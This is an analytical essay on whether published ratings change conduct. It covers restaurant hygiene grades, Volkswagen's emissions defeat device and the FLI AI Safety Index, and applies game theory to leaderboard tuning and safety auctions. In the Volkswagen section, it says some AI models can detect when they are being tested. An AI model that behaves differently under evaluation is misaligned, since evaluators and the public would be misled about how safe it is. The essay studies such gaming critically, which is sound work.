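In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade after each hygiene inspection, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the grade in the window.

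*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. It also found that a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B.

Inspectors might just have become more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at illness. They explained in Choices, a magazine on agricultural economics, that they counted hospital admissions because most people with food poisoning stay at home and never appear in any central record. Admissions for illnesses that usually come from food fell by about 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. Simon, Leslie and colleagues, including several public health researchers, later estimated the fall at 13.1%.

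These results influenced policy in many places. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that people had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates the researchers identified over adopting restaurant grades. Ho and colleagues had themselves accepted that grading reduced illness until they planned an experiment in Seattle and noticed how much hospital admissions vary by chance.

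They collected records going back to 1983 and found another explanation. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, mostly from contaminated eggs, had hit the south of the state and peaked around 1994. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they showed the decline but not the outbreak before it. Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, yet its illness rate fell just as far:

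| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (grades from 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, although none had. The estimated fall in illness was about 24% to 27% both there and in Los Angeles. They also compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California using a corrected model, and the estimated effect of mandatory grades was zero. The margin of error is about 20% either way, so the grades could still have prevented some illness.

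Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall was still clear in comparison with central and northern California. They agreed that it wasn't significant in comparison with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might also have affected neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) called this implausible in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and illness there had been falling since 1994. The original method also detects an effect across the region in the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have reached most of the county's 20,000 or more restaurants. The outbreak explains this timing much better than the grades do.

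Nobody in this exchange challenged the findings on scores and revenue. The Los Angeles grades therefore seem to have changed what inspectors recorded and where people ate, but there is no reliable evidence that fewer people fell ill. In New York City, researchers reported fewer salmonella cases after letter grades began, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). The Los Angeles dispute is a reason to check what else changed in New York at the time.

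Inspectors can also introduce errors. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) analyzed more than 700,000 inspections, and the Transparency Policy Project reports that it found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. AI company scorecards also depend on human graders, so they could have the same problems.

### The car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation in September 2015. According to the EPA's description, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software compared the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure with the official test procedure. In a laboratory, for instance, a car's wheels turn on rollers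 while its steering wheel hardly moves.

Volkswagen's software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles. The EPA then told all carmakers that it would add tests to detect such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

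Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests to meet a legal limit, not to climb a public ranking, so the case isn't evidence that publishing scores leads to cheating. It does show that test results can be badly misleading when the product can detect the test, as some AI models can.

### Which conditions mattered?

| | Did the test resemble real use? | Could those rated choose what counted? | Did the test change? |
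|---|---|---|---|
| Crash tests | Staged, but the side rating predicted deaths | No, but carmakers knew which side IIHS would hit | Yes, IIHS added the passenger's side and a tougher side test |
| Heart surgery | Yes, it counted real deaths | Yes, surgeons could turn patients away | Pennsylvania later added a report on heart attack patients |
| Restaurants | Inspectors saw real kitchens, about twice a year | Mostly not, since inspectors chose the day | No change reported in these studies |
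| Volkswagen | Only while the car detected a test | In effect, since software chose when to clean the exhaust | Yes, the EPA added checks for such software |

Realistic tests didn't always produce useful ratings. The surgery report cards counted actual deaths, but they had the worst measured effect on the people they were meant to protect, because surgeons could choose whom to operate on. The crash tests were artificial, but carmakers couldn't avoid the hard cases by turning away certain drivers. AI developers have more control than carmakers because they can choose which version of a model to submit and which requests it will refuse.

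Carmakers also knew where IIHS would hit the car, so they could protect that side first. Restaurants didn't know when inspectors would come, which made it harder to clean up only for the inspection. An evaluator can similarly make an AI test less predictable by varying the hazards, languages and tools it covers.

Changing the test helps only if the evaluator does it quickly enough. IIHS took five years to start rating the passenger's side, and the EPA's notice covered Volkswagen cars going back to the 2009 model year. AI companies release new models every few months, so after a delay that long, most models that benefited from a weak test would already be out of use.

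These cases offer better evidence about tuning than about competition for rank. Every carmaker can earn a good rating and every restaurant an A, so one company's success doesn't lower another's rating. None of the studies measured whether companies released products sooner or cut other safety work because a rival had scored higher.

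## Have public rankings changed what AI companies do?

Even without good public records of harm, outsiders can check whether AI companies changed their practices after public rankings began. The Future of Life Institute published four editions of its AI Safety Index between December 2024 and July 2026. During that time, several companies disclosed more about their safety work, and a few followed the institute's advice. But according to the institute's reviewers, four companies also weakened their promises to stop development if it became too dangerous.

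The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) warns that competition can lead companies to put profits before safety and presents the Index as a way to improve incentives. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on the Index's first panel, told the institute that such evaluations could encourage competitors to behave more responsibly.

### How reviewers arrive at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find faults in its models. Staff collected most of the evidence from company documents, news reports and benchmark results. The institute also sent each company 35 questions on matters that companies rarely disclose, including their whistleblower rules.

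The seven reviewers then graded the companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

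Each domain counts equally, although the safety frameworks domain has four indicators and information sharing has ten. Reviewers choose their own weights within a domain. If they weighted indicators equally, each information-sharing indicator would make up a sixtieth of the overall score. One of those ten is whether the company answered the survey, so going from the worst mark to the best on it would add 4.0/60, or about 0.07. In December 2025, Meta had not answered the survey and scored 0.02 below the Chinese company Z.ai, which had. Answering could perhaps have moved Meta up a place.

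The institute picks companies for its safety ranking partly by their positions on Arena's capability leaderboard. DeepSeek had no model near the top ten when the institute chose companies in April 2026, and it stayed in the ranking for one more edition only because it was still investing heavily. A company that slowed down to be safer could therefore eventually be dropped from the ranking.

### Four editions of grades

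| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
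| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Six companies appear in every edition. Their average score rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, then fell to 1.63. Most of the gain came from the leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose average rose from 1.67 in the first edition to 2.32 in July 2026. The average for Meta, Z.ai and xAI rose from 0.84 to 0.95. This pattern fits the discouragement effect, but the leading companies may just have more people to write safety documents.

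Small differences mean little. If five reviewers grade a domain, the overall score moves by 0.01 when one of them raises a grade by a single step, such as from C to C+. OpenAI's letter grade fell in July 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, the equivalent of three such steps. (The institute's table gives OpenAI a C, but its text gives a C+.)

### Changes in the grading

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Companies that answered the survey |
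|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 2 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 3 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 5 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 5 |

The six companies' average rose most between the first two editions, by 0.32, and about half of that rise came from one domain. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) called this domain "Transparency & Communication" and included lobbying against safety laws in it. By July 2025 the institute had renamed it "Information Sharing" and moved lobbying to governance. Anthropic's grade in the domain rose from D+ to A− and Google DeepMind's from D to B, although neither company had answered the survey questions for either edition. Both companies may have become more open in those seven months, but the new criteria probably explain much of the change.

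OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the same edition. The institute's announcement, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), credits this partly to OpenAI's greater transparency, including its public whistleblowing policy and its answers to the survey. But both companies received a B for information sharing. The whistleblowing policy counted towards governance, where OpenAI did gain on Google DeepMind. It gained even more in current harms, where its grade rose from D+ to B while Google DeepMind's stayed at C+. In 2024, reviewers had described OpenAI's models as particularly easy to jailbreak. By July 2025, the institute had replaced both jailbreak rankings from the 2024 edition.

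Other changes make the early editions hard to compare. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, graded them for the July 2025 edition, whereas the institute's own reviewers graded them in 2026. The first edition also used results from Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, an older scorecard of what developers disclose, published in October 2023 and May 2024. Later editions of the Safety Index don't list it as an indicator. Stanford's index could serve as a second record of companies' responses, but it covers only disclosure, so higher scores wouldn't show that models had become safer.

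The last two editions are the easiest to compare because the July 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from December 2025, and six of its seven reviewers had served on the previous panel. The institute added two indicators to the current harms category, one on serious incidents and one on military use.

### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The table compares their grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

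| Domain | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ | D | D− |
| Current harms | D+ | D− | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C− | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information sharing | D− | D+ | C | D |

Meta gained most in information sharing, in the first edition for which it completed the survey. Its framework also gave more detail about how it identifies risks. Some of the improvement was in conduct, since reviewers found that Meta had run more of its own evaluations and allowed more by outsiders. But its grade for current harms fell. One reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety, the kind of event the new incidents indicator covers.

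Meta would have risen to fourth place even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. A news report that gave only Meta's new rank would have shown an improvement whether or not its score had risen.

xAI lost most in governance and information sharing. It had answered the survey for the first three editions but didn't for the fourth. Reviewers also said that their governance grades for the lower-ranked companies depended largely on missing evidence. In 2024, xAI told the institute that it had no safety team yet but had started interviewing, and in July 2026 reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful one. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

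The scale also limits how far a bad record can lower a grade. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. But xAI already had an F for current harms, so even a much worse record could hardly reduce its score.

### Who answers the survey

Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new to the survey when Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had answered before. After Meta answered in July 2026, every company in the top four had taken part.

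The clearest sign that companies pay attention to the Index comes from Max Tegmark, the institute's president. He told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that the industry had begun to take the Index more seriously. In July 2026 he went further, claiming that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Tegmark has an interest in the Index's success, and neither article includes confirmation from a company.

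The survey also became easier to answer, going from 85 questions in the first version to 34 in the July 2025 version. In the first edition, a company that didn't engage lost one grade step in transparency, which lowered its overall score by about 0.05. It could avoid that loss by engaging, without making its models any safer.

Companies' grades didn't always improve when they answered. Google DeepMind's information-sharing grade fell from B to C in the first edition for which it answered. By then lobbying counted towards that grade again, and the institute was advising Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws. The company may have gained marks for its answers but lost more for its lobbying.

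### Which advice did companies follow?

In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute advises each company on how to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". Because each recommendation names a specific action, comparing the recommendations with the findings a year later tests the index's influence better than the grades do.

| Advice in July 2025 | Company | Position in July 2026 |
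|---|---|---|
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic | Published |
| | Google DeepMind, Meta | Some details disclosed, but no full policy published |
| | xAI | Not published |
| Strengthen the draft safety framework | xAI | Published and updated, but reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" |
| Publish a safety framework | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Not published |
| Do more risk assessment | Meta | More internal and external evaluations |
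| Publish a concrete plan for controlling AI as capable as people | All seven | No credible plan, according to reviewers |

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the most promising case of a ranking changing what a company does. In July 2025, only OpenAI had published such a policy, and the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to do the same. By the time of the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025), Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised a public version, which it published before the next edition. This sequence is consistent with a company copying a rival after a ranking points out the difference. But California also passed a law in 2025 that requires leading developers to disclose safety information, and Anthropic may have been planning to publish anyway.

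OpenAI published its own policy only after the press reported that its agreements stopped people from criticising the company. Journalists can therefore push a company to disclose something even when there is no ranking.

Laws and earlier promises could also explain the new safety frameworks. All six companies in the first edition had promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to write one. Three had done so by that December, and xAI and Meta followed in 2025. The institute notes that companies published and updated frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Z.ai, the sixth company, appeared in all four editions but still had no published framework in July 2026.

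Companies mostly followed the advice that was easier to carry out. Publishing an existing policy takes little work, while a plan for controlling very powerful AI would require solving hard research problems. At least one expensive practice seems to have declined. In July 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company that had run a trial with human participants to measure how much its flagship model could help someone develop a biological weapon. A year later, no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed.

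### Mistral's objection

Mistral, the French company in last place, complained to Axios that the Index penalises open models. The company argued that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few powerful companies.

Mistral has a point about some indicators, such as whether a developer stops customers from training away a model's safeguards. That is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral had no published framework or why its models did badly on safety benchmarks. In its statement, Mistral defended its approach and didn't promise any changes.

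Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. A company that considers the panel biased may take a low grade less seriously. Customers who don't share those concerns may do the same, which would further reduce the pressure on the company.

### Weaker promises to pause

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems became too dangerous. Reviewers said that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier commitment, and that OpenAI's updated framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors did.

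The clearest case is Anthropic, whose safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Reviewers described the remaining commitment as one to consider a pause, depending on rivals.

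The old and new rules differ by one condition:

- Old rule: pause if the safeguards are inadequate.
- New rule: consider a pause if the safeguards are inadequate and the company has a significant lead.

The second condition isn't met in a close race, so the rule requires the least of the company when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, leaders also take few precautions when their lead is small.

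Leads on a capability ranking can be very small. The first edition of the Index listed Arena scores from November 2024, when OpenAI's flagship model had 1300 points and Anthropic's had 1284. On Arena's scale, a 16-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons. Anthropic could measure its lead in some other way, but a public ranking with the top models almost level would make it easier to argue that nobody has a significant lead.

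There is a serious argument for such clauses, but it holds only if the developer that stays in the race remains careful. Suppose a careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it won, and its rival a 30% chance. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 20%. If the careful developer pauses and the rival wins, the risk rises to 30%, so pausing alone makes things worse unless it persuades the rival to stop too. But the risk is also 30% if the careful developer keeps racing and lowers its safeguards to the rival's level.

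Clauses of this kind can also lead other companies to relax their rules after one does. Suppose five developers each independently have a 10% chance of relaxing their rules in a given year. If their promises are unconditional, an average of 0.5 developers per year will do so. If each developer may relax its rules as soon as any other does, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that all five could. A safety ranking could make this less likely if rivals score well, or more likely if one of them gets an F.

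By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all these proposals required several companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop together on terms that outsiders could verify. That condition addresses the fear that rivals will overtake a company that stops alone. A company that has weakened its promise might still pause after a serious incident, so the new wording doesn't show what it will do.

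Anthropic's overall score in the Index fell by only 0.01 after it weakened its promise, and the company stayed 0.38 ahead of OpenAI. One reviewer wrote that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− in that edition. Meta's rose from D+ to C−, OpenAI's stayed the same and only Google DeepMind's fell. Reviewers liked the extra detail in Anthropic's framework and its provisions for outside review. These apparently outweighed the weaker promise, so a company that cared only about its rank would have had little reason to keep the original one.

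### Have capability rankings shortened testing?

A ranking could also do harm if companies skipped tests to regain first place on a capability leaderboard. Tegmark told Kulp that companies always have an incentive to release products before their competitors rather than spend more time on safety. According to Hardin, the July 2025 panel worried that competition seemed to be leading companies to neglect safety or define it too narrowly. Neither Tegmark nor the panel singled out leaderboards as the cause.

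The release dates look like a race. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its winter edition on 8 November 2025. The edition was already out of date when it came out on 2 December, because all four leading American developers had since released new models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Such a cluster is weaker evidence than it seems. If each company released a model every 30 days on its own schedule, all four would release one in a given 24-day period about 41% of the time. If each released one every 60 days, this would happen less than 3% of the time. So the cluster is surprising only if releases are usually rare, and even then the companies could be competing for customers rather than rank.

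There is also little evidence about testing. The first edition recorded that outside testers had several weeks to test OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro before release. None of the 37 indicators in the latest edition measures testing time, so a company could halve it without directly affecting any of them. In December 2025 the institute advised xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4, but this doesn't show whether xAI had cut its testing short or never planned more.

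OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after the model had been widely used inside the company. No other company explained how the timing of outside testing related to internal use, so OpenAI may look worse than rivals that said nothing. Staff can also start using a model early because it helps them work, whether or not anyone ranks it.

Meta's customised version of Llama 4 is evidence of tuning to a capability leaderboard, but it doesn't show whether Meta tested the model for less time.

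### Rank, money and governments

Companies that lead in capability also tend to attract customers, investment and government contracts, so it is hard to tell which of these they are racing for. Rival releases with nearly equal scores could provide a test. Suppose company A's top-ranked model scores 1300 and a rival releases one that scores either 1302 or 1298. The commercial threat is almost the same either way, but A loses first place only if the rival scores 1302. If companies in A's position brought their next release forward after losing first place but not after narrowly keeping it, rank itself would probably be the reason. Researchers would need many such cases, and the few leading developers may not provide enough.

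Military work shows that a safety grade can have little influence on what companies do. The first edition listed military uses among its indicators, yet between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military applications, according to the Future of Life Institute. Defence contracts bring revenue and influence, while one indicator among dozens can change a score only slightly. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, but it cited concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, not its grade.

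Governments can also slow companies down. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds. None of the four editions is known to have changed a release so directly.

### How much can publication explain?

The Index offers a rough substitute for a comparison group of unranked companies, because companies joined it at different times: DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. If being ranked improved safety practices, companies that had been in the Index longer should score higher. In July 2026, the newcomer Mistral came last, which fits. But Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87 in its second edition, almost the same as Z.ai's 0.88 in its fourth, and xAI scored lower than both after four editions.

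Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because the institute chose the most capable companies first and has no grades for companies from before they joined the Index. A later edition could also grade new entrants on their past practices, using documents from earlier years. Researchers could then see whether companies began to improve before joining or only afterwards.

For now, the evidence of an effect is strongest for disclosure. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all began to answer a survey that exists only because of the Index, so its publication almost certainly caused those answers. It may also have sped up Anthropic's whistleblowing policy. Meta's extra evaluations are the most likely example of an effect on safety work itself, but new laws and pressure from customers could explain them equally well. The Index's grades were not enough to stop four companies from weakening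 their promises to pause, which were among their most important safety commitments, though the companies might have weakened them further without the Index.

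## Which rules for testing and publishing reduce racing and tuning?

A leaderboard's publisher controls how it tests models and what it publishes, but it has little control over what companies gain from a high rank, because customers and investors mostly decide that. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) used game theory to study how testing rules affect tuning, and analysed a rule that could make tuning unprofitable.

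### A competition that never settles

In their game, each developer has a model of fixed quality. The developers know how good all the models are, but the publisher doesn't. Each developer decides how much to tune its model to the test, without seeing what the others decide, and the publisher then ranks the models by score. Developer *i*'s payoff is

$$u_i = R_k - c(e_i)$$

Here *k* is the developer's rank, $R_k$ is the reward for that rank, $e_i$ is the amount of tuning and *c* is its cost.

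An invented example with two developers shows the problem. Without tuning, A's model scores 80 and B's scores 78. Each week of tuning adds a point and costs $1 million. First place is worth $5.5 million and second place nothing, and A wins ties because its model is better. Starting from no tuning, the developers take turns to choose their best reply to the other's plan:

| Step | Who changes plan | A's weeks of tuning | B's weeks of tuning | A's score | B's score | First place |
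|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0 | 3 | 80 | 81 | B |
| 2 | A | 1 | 3 | 81 | 81 | A |
| 3 | B | 1 | 4 | 81 | 82 | B |
| 4 | A | 2 | 4 | 82 | 82 | A |
| 5 | B | 2 | 5 | 82 | 83 | B |
| 6 | A | 3 | 5 | 83 | 83 | A |
| 7 | B | 3 | 0 | 83 | 78 | A |
| 8 | A | 0 | 0 | 80 | 78 | A |

At step 7, B would need six weeks of tuning to win, which would cost more than the prize is worth, so it drops out. A then has no reason to tune, but once it stops, B can win again with three weeks of tuning, and the cycle restarts. Whatever the two plans are, at least one developer would do better by changing its own. A real company can't get back the weeks it has already spent, but it can choose again with each new model.

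Chen and colleagues prove that if the game has a Nash equilibrium, nobody tunes in it and the ranking matches the models' quality. That equilibrium exists only if, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, overtaking would cost the lower developer at least as much as it would gain:

$$c(e_{\text{overtake}}) \geq R_{k-1} - R_k$$

There is no equilibrium if, for even one pair, overtaking costs less than the difference in reward. In the example, B's three weeks cost $3 million, so neither developer would tune if first place were worth $3 million or less.

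The proof also assumes that the cost of tuning rises at least in proportion to the amount of tuning, that extra tuning never becomes more productive, that a weaker model can catch up no more easily at higher scores, and that ties do not favour the weaker model.

The incentive to tune therefore comes from large differences in reward between neighbouring ranks and small differences in score. Some passages of the paper attribute it to small differences in reward, but its theorem implies the opposite. The developer in second place has a strong reason to tune if only first place matters, but less reason if rewards fall gradually from one rank to the next, because moving up one place then brings little gain.

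The paper's summary states that no Nash equilibrium exists, but the proof covers only equilibria in which each developer chooses a fixed amount of tuning. Developers could also vary the amount at random so that rivals can't predict it. If A and B can tune for any part of a week, then in the standard solution for an all-pay auction they spend a combined average of $3.5 million on tuning, and the weaker model comes first 43% of the time.

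### Preparing every model for the test

Chen and colleagues analyse a remedy called tune-before-test, which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt proposed in 2025. Before scoring the models, the evaluator trains each one on the same amount of test-like material. This training resembles the extra practice that removed newer models' lead on MMLU, but the publisher announces it in advance, so developers can take it into account.

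The method works because tuning has diminishing returns. Suppose each week of tuning closes half the distance between a model's score and its ceiling, which is 90 for A and 88 for B:

| Preparation by the evaluator | A's score | B's score | Extra tuning B needs to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 78 | 0.3 weeks |
| 1 week | 85 | 83 | 0.7 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 87.5 | 85.5 | 2.3 weeks |
| 3 weeks | 88.75 | 86.75 | B can't overtake |

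A's lead stays at two points, but B finds it harder and harder to close. Once overtaking A is no longer worth it to B, neither developer has a reason to tune.

To estimate the size of this effect, Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a benchmark in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. They trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each and fitted curves to the results. According to the curves, a developer could change the ranking with 18 extra steps if the evaluator did no preparation, but would need at least 384,668 extra steps if the evaluator did 3,000 steps of preparation.

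That last figure extrapolates to about 128 times the length of the longest training run, so it is very uncertain. The five models also differ much more than close rivals do, since each has at least twice as many parameters as the next smaller one. On another benchmark, HellaSwag, no amount of extra training let smaller models catch up with larger ones, so developers would have had no reason to tune even without the remedy. Two rivals with nearly equal models could probably overtake each other with far less extra training than the Winogrande figures suggest.

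The evaluator may need far fewer than 3,000 steps of preparation. Using a rougher formula and the same curves, Chen and colleagues calculate that about four steps would be enough if moving up a place is worth 1,000 steps of tuning to a company. But the formula leaves out a constant factor, and a publisher would have to know how much companies value moving up a place to use it.

### Do the assumptions hold?

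The game leaves out randomness, while real scores contain noise. Chen and colleagues suggest treating the scores as averages over many tests, but companies are rewarded for the scores that the publisher releases. With noise, the cycle can end even though companies keep tuning to the test.

Suppose the gap between A's and B's scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, and first place is worth $20 million. Each week of tuning still adds a point, but the total cost rises from $0.5 million for one week to $2 million for two and $4.5 million for three. Each developer would then tune for about 1.8 weeks, and neither could gain by changing its plan. A would keep its two-point lead on average, but B would rank first 31% of the time. If preparation by the evaluator halved the points gained from each week of tuning, both developers would still tune, but for only about 0.9 weeks.

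Developers also don't know exactly how good their rivals' models are. They can test released models, but not those due next month. A developer that is unsure whether it will be ahead may tune a little as insurance, even if overtaking a rival turns out to be unnecessary or too expensive. Chen and colleagues leave noise and this uncertainty to future work.

The main practical obstacle is that an evaluator can't train a closed model that runs only on its developer's servers. The developer would have to hand over the model or do the training itself. If the developer did the training, the evaluator would need a way to check that it had used the right amount of the right material. A leaderboard that applied the method only to open models would give them extra preparation that closed models didn't get.

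The paper's analysis can also allow for developers whose tuning costs differ by a fixed multiple, but this changes the score curves, which may then break the assumption about catching up. A weaker developer with much cheaper tuning could still overtake a stronger one.

### Would the same preparation suit safety tests?

On many safety tests, this preparation would hide differences between released models that the public needs to know about. Suppose A's released model refuses 95% of harmful requests and B's refuses 60%. If the evaluator trained both on similar requests first, both might refuse 97%. B would then tie with A, although B's customers use a model that refuses only 60%.

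The game treats all training for the test as waste, but training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it safer in use. A developer that expected the evaluator to do this training might skip it, so a rule meant to reduce tuning could lead to corner-cutting.

The method makes more sense for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Anyone can train an open model further, so its score on release may understate what an attacker could get out of it. If the evaluator first trained every model on similar questions, the scores would be closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, and developers would find it harder to hide what their models know. But Chen and colleagues tested no safety benchmarks, and their theorem doesn't cover this use, because tuning raises scores in their game and developers want low scores on these tests.

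### A pass mark or a prize

A pass mark, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, lets every developer succeed and removes the reward for overtaking a rival. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) compares a pass mark with a contest. In both, a regulator blocks the release of any model that fails.

If a test has only a pass mark, developers spend just enough on safety to pass. Suppose a company must spend $20 million on safety to pass, and releasing its model is worth $50 million. It keeps $30 million if it spends $20 million, and $25 million if it spends $25 million. A company whose model is worth $19 million won't submit it.

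The minimum can still be a large improvement if competition would otherwise push safety lower. In the earlier race between two equally matched developers, each chose a safety level of 0.25. A pass mark of 0.6 would raise both to 0.6 and reduce the chance of disaster from 75% to 40%, if the test measured real safety and the regulator could enforce the result.

To encourage developers to go further, Bornstein and colleagues propose an all-pay auction. The regulator sorts the models that pass into random pairs and gives a prize to the developer of the safer model in each pair. The prize could be a tax credit or a faster review of the model. A developer's best choice is to spend

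$$b = p + vF(v) - \int_0^v F(z)\,dz$$

Here *p* is the cost of passing, *v* is what the prize is worth to the developer, and *F(v)* is the probability that a rival values it less.

Suppose companies value the prize at anywhere from nothing to $10 million, with every value equally likely. The formula then becomes 20 + *v*²/20, in millions of dollars. A company that values the prize at $2 million spends $20.2 million, one that values it at $6 million spends $21.8 million, and one that values it at $10 million spends $25 million. Companies that value the prize less add little because they lose the extra money whether or not they win.

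The prize also attracts more companies. Suppose the company whose model is worth $19 million values the prize at $6 million. It has a 60% chance of winning, worth $3.6 million, and spends $1.8 million more than the minimum. It now expects to gain $0.8 million by taking part, whereas it would have lost $1 million under the pass mark alone.

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by about 20% and participation by about 15%. They calculated these figures by assuming how much companies value releases and prizes, and didn't study how real developers behave. They also tested the mathematics by simulating 100,000 contests to check that a company does worse if it departs from the formula.

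Their one study of trained models supports only the assumption that more compliance costs more. They trained image classifiers on sets of faces with between 5% and 50% from minority groups. As that share rose, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Collecting more images of minority groups costs money, so the fairer models were more expensive in this case.

The auction fails if developers can raise the compliance score more cheaply by tuning than by safety work. If tuning costs a third as much per point as safety work, the company in the example could pass by spending about $7 million on tuning instead of $20 million on safety. With only a pass mark, it would stop there, but the prize is a stronger incentive and would lead it to tune further. Bornstein and colleagues leave the design of a reliable evaluation to future work and suggest audits and legal penalties to keep developers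 honest.

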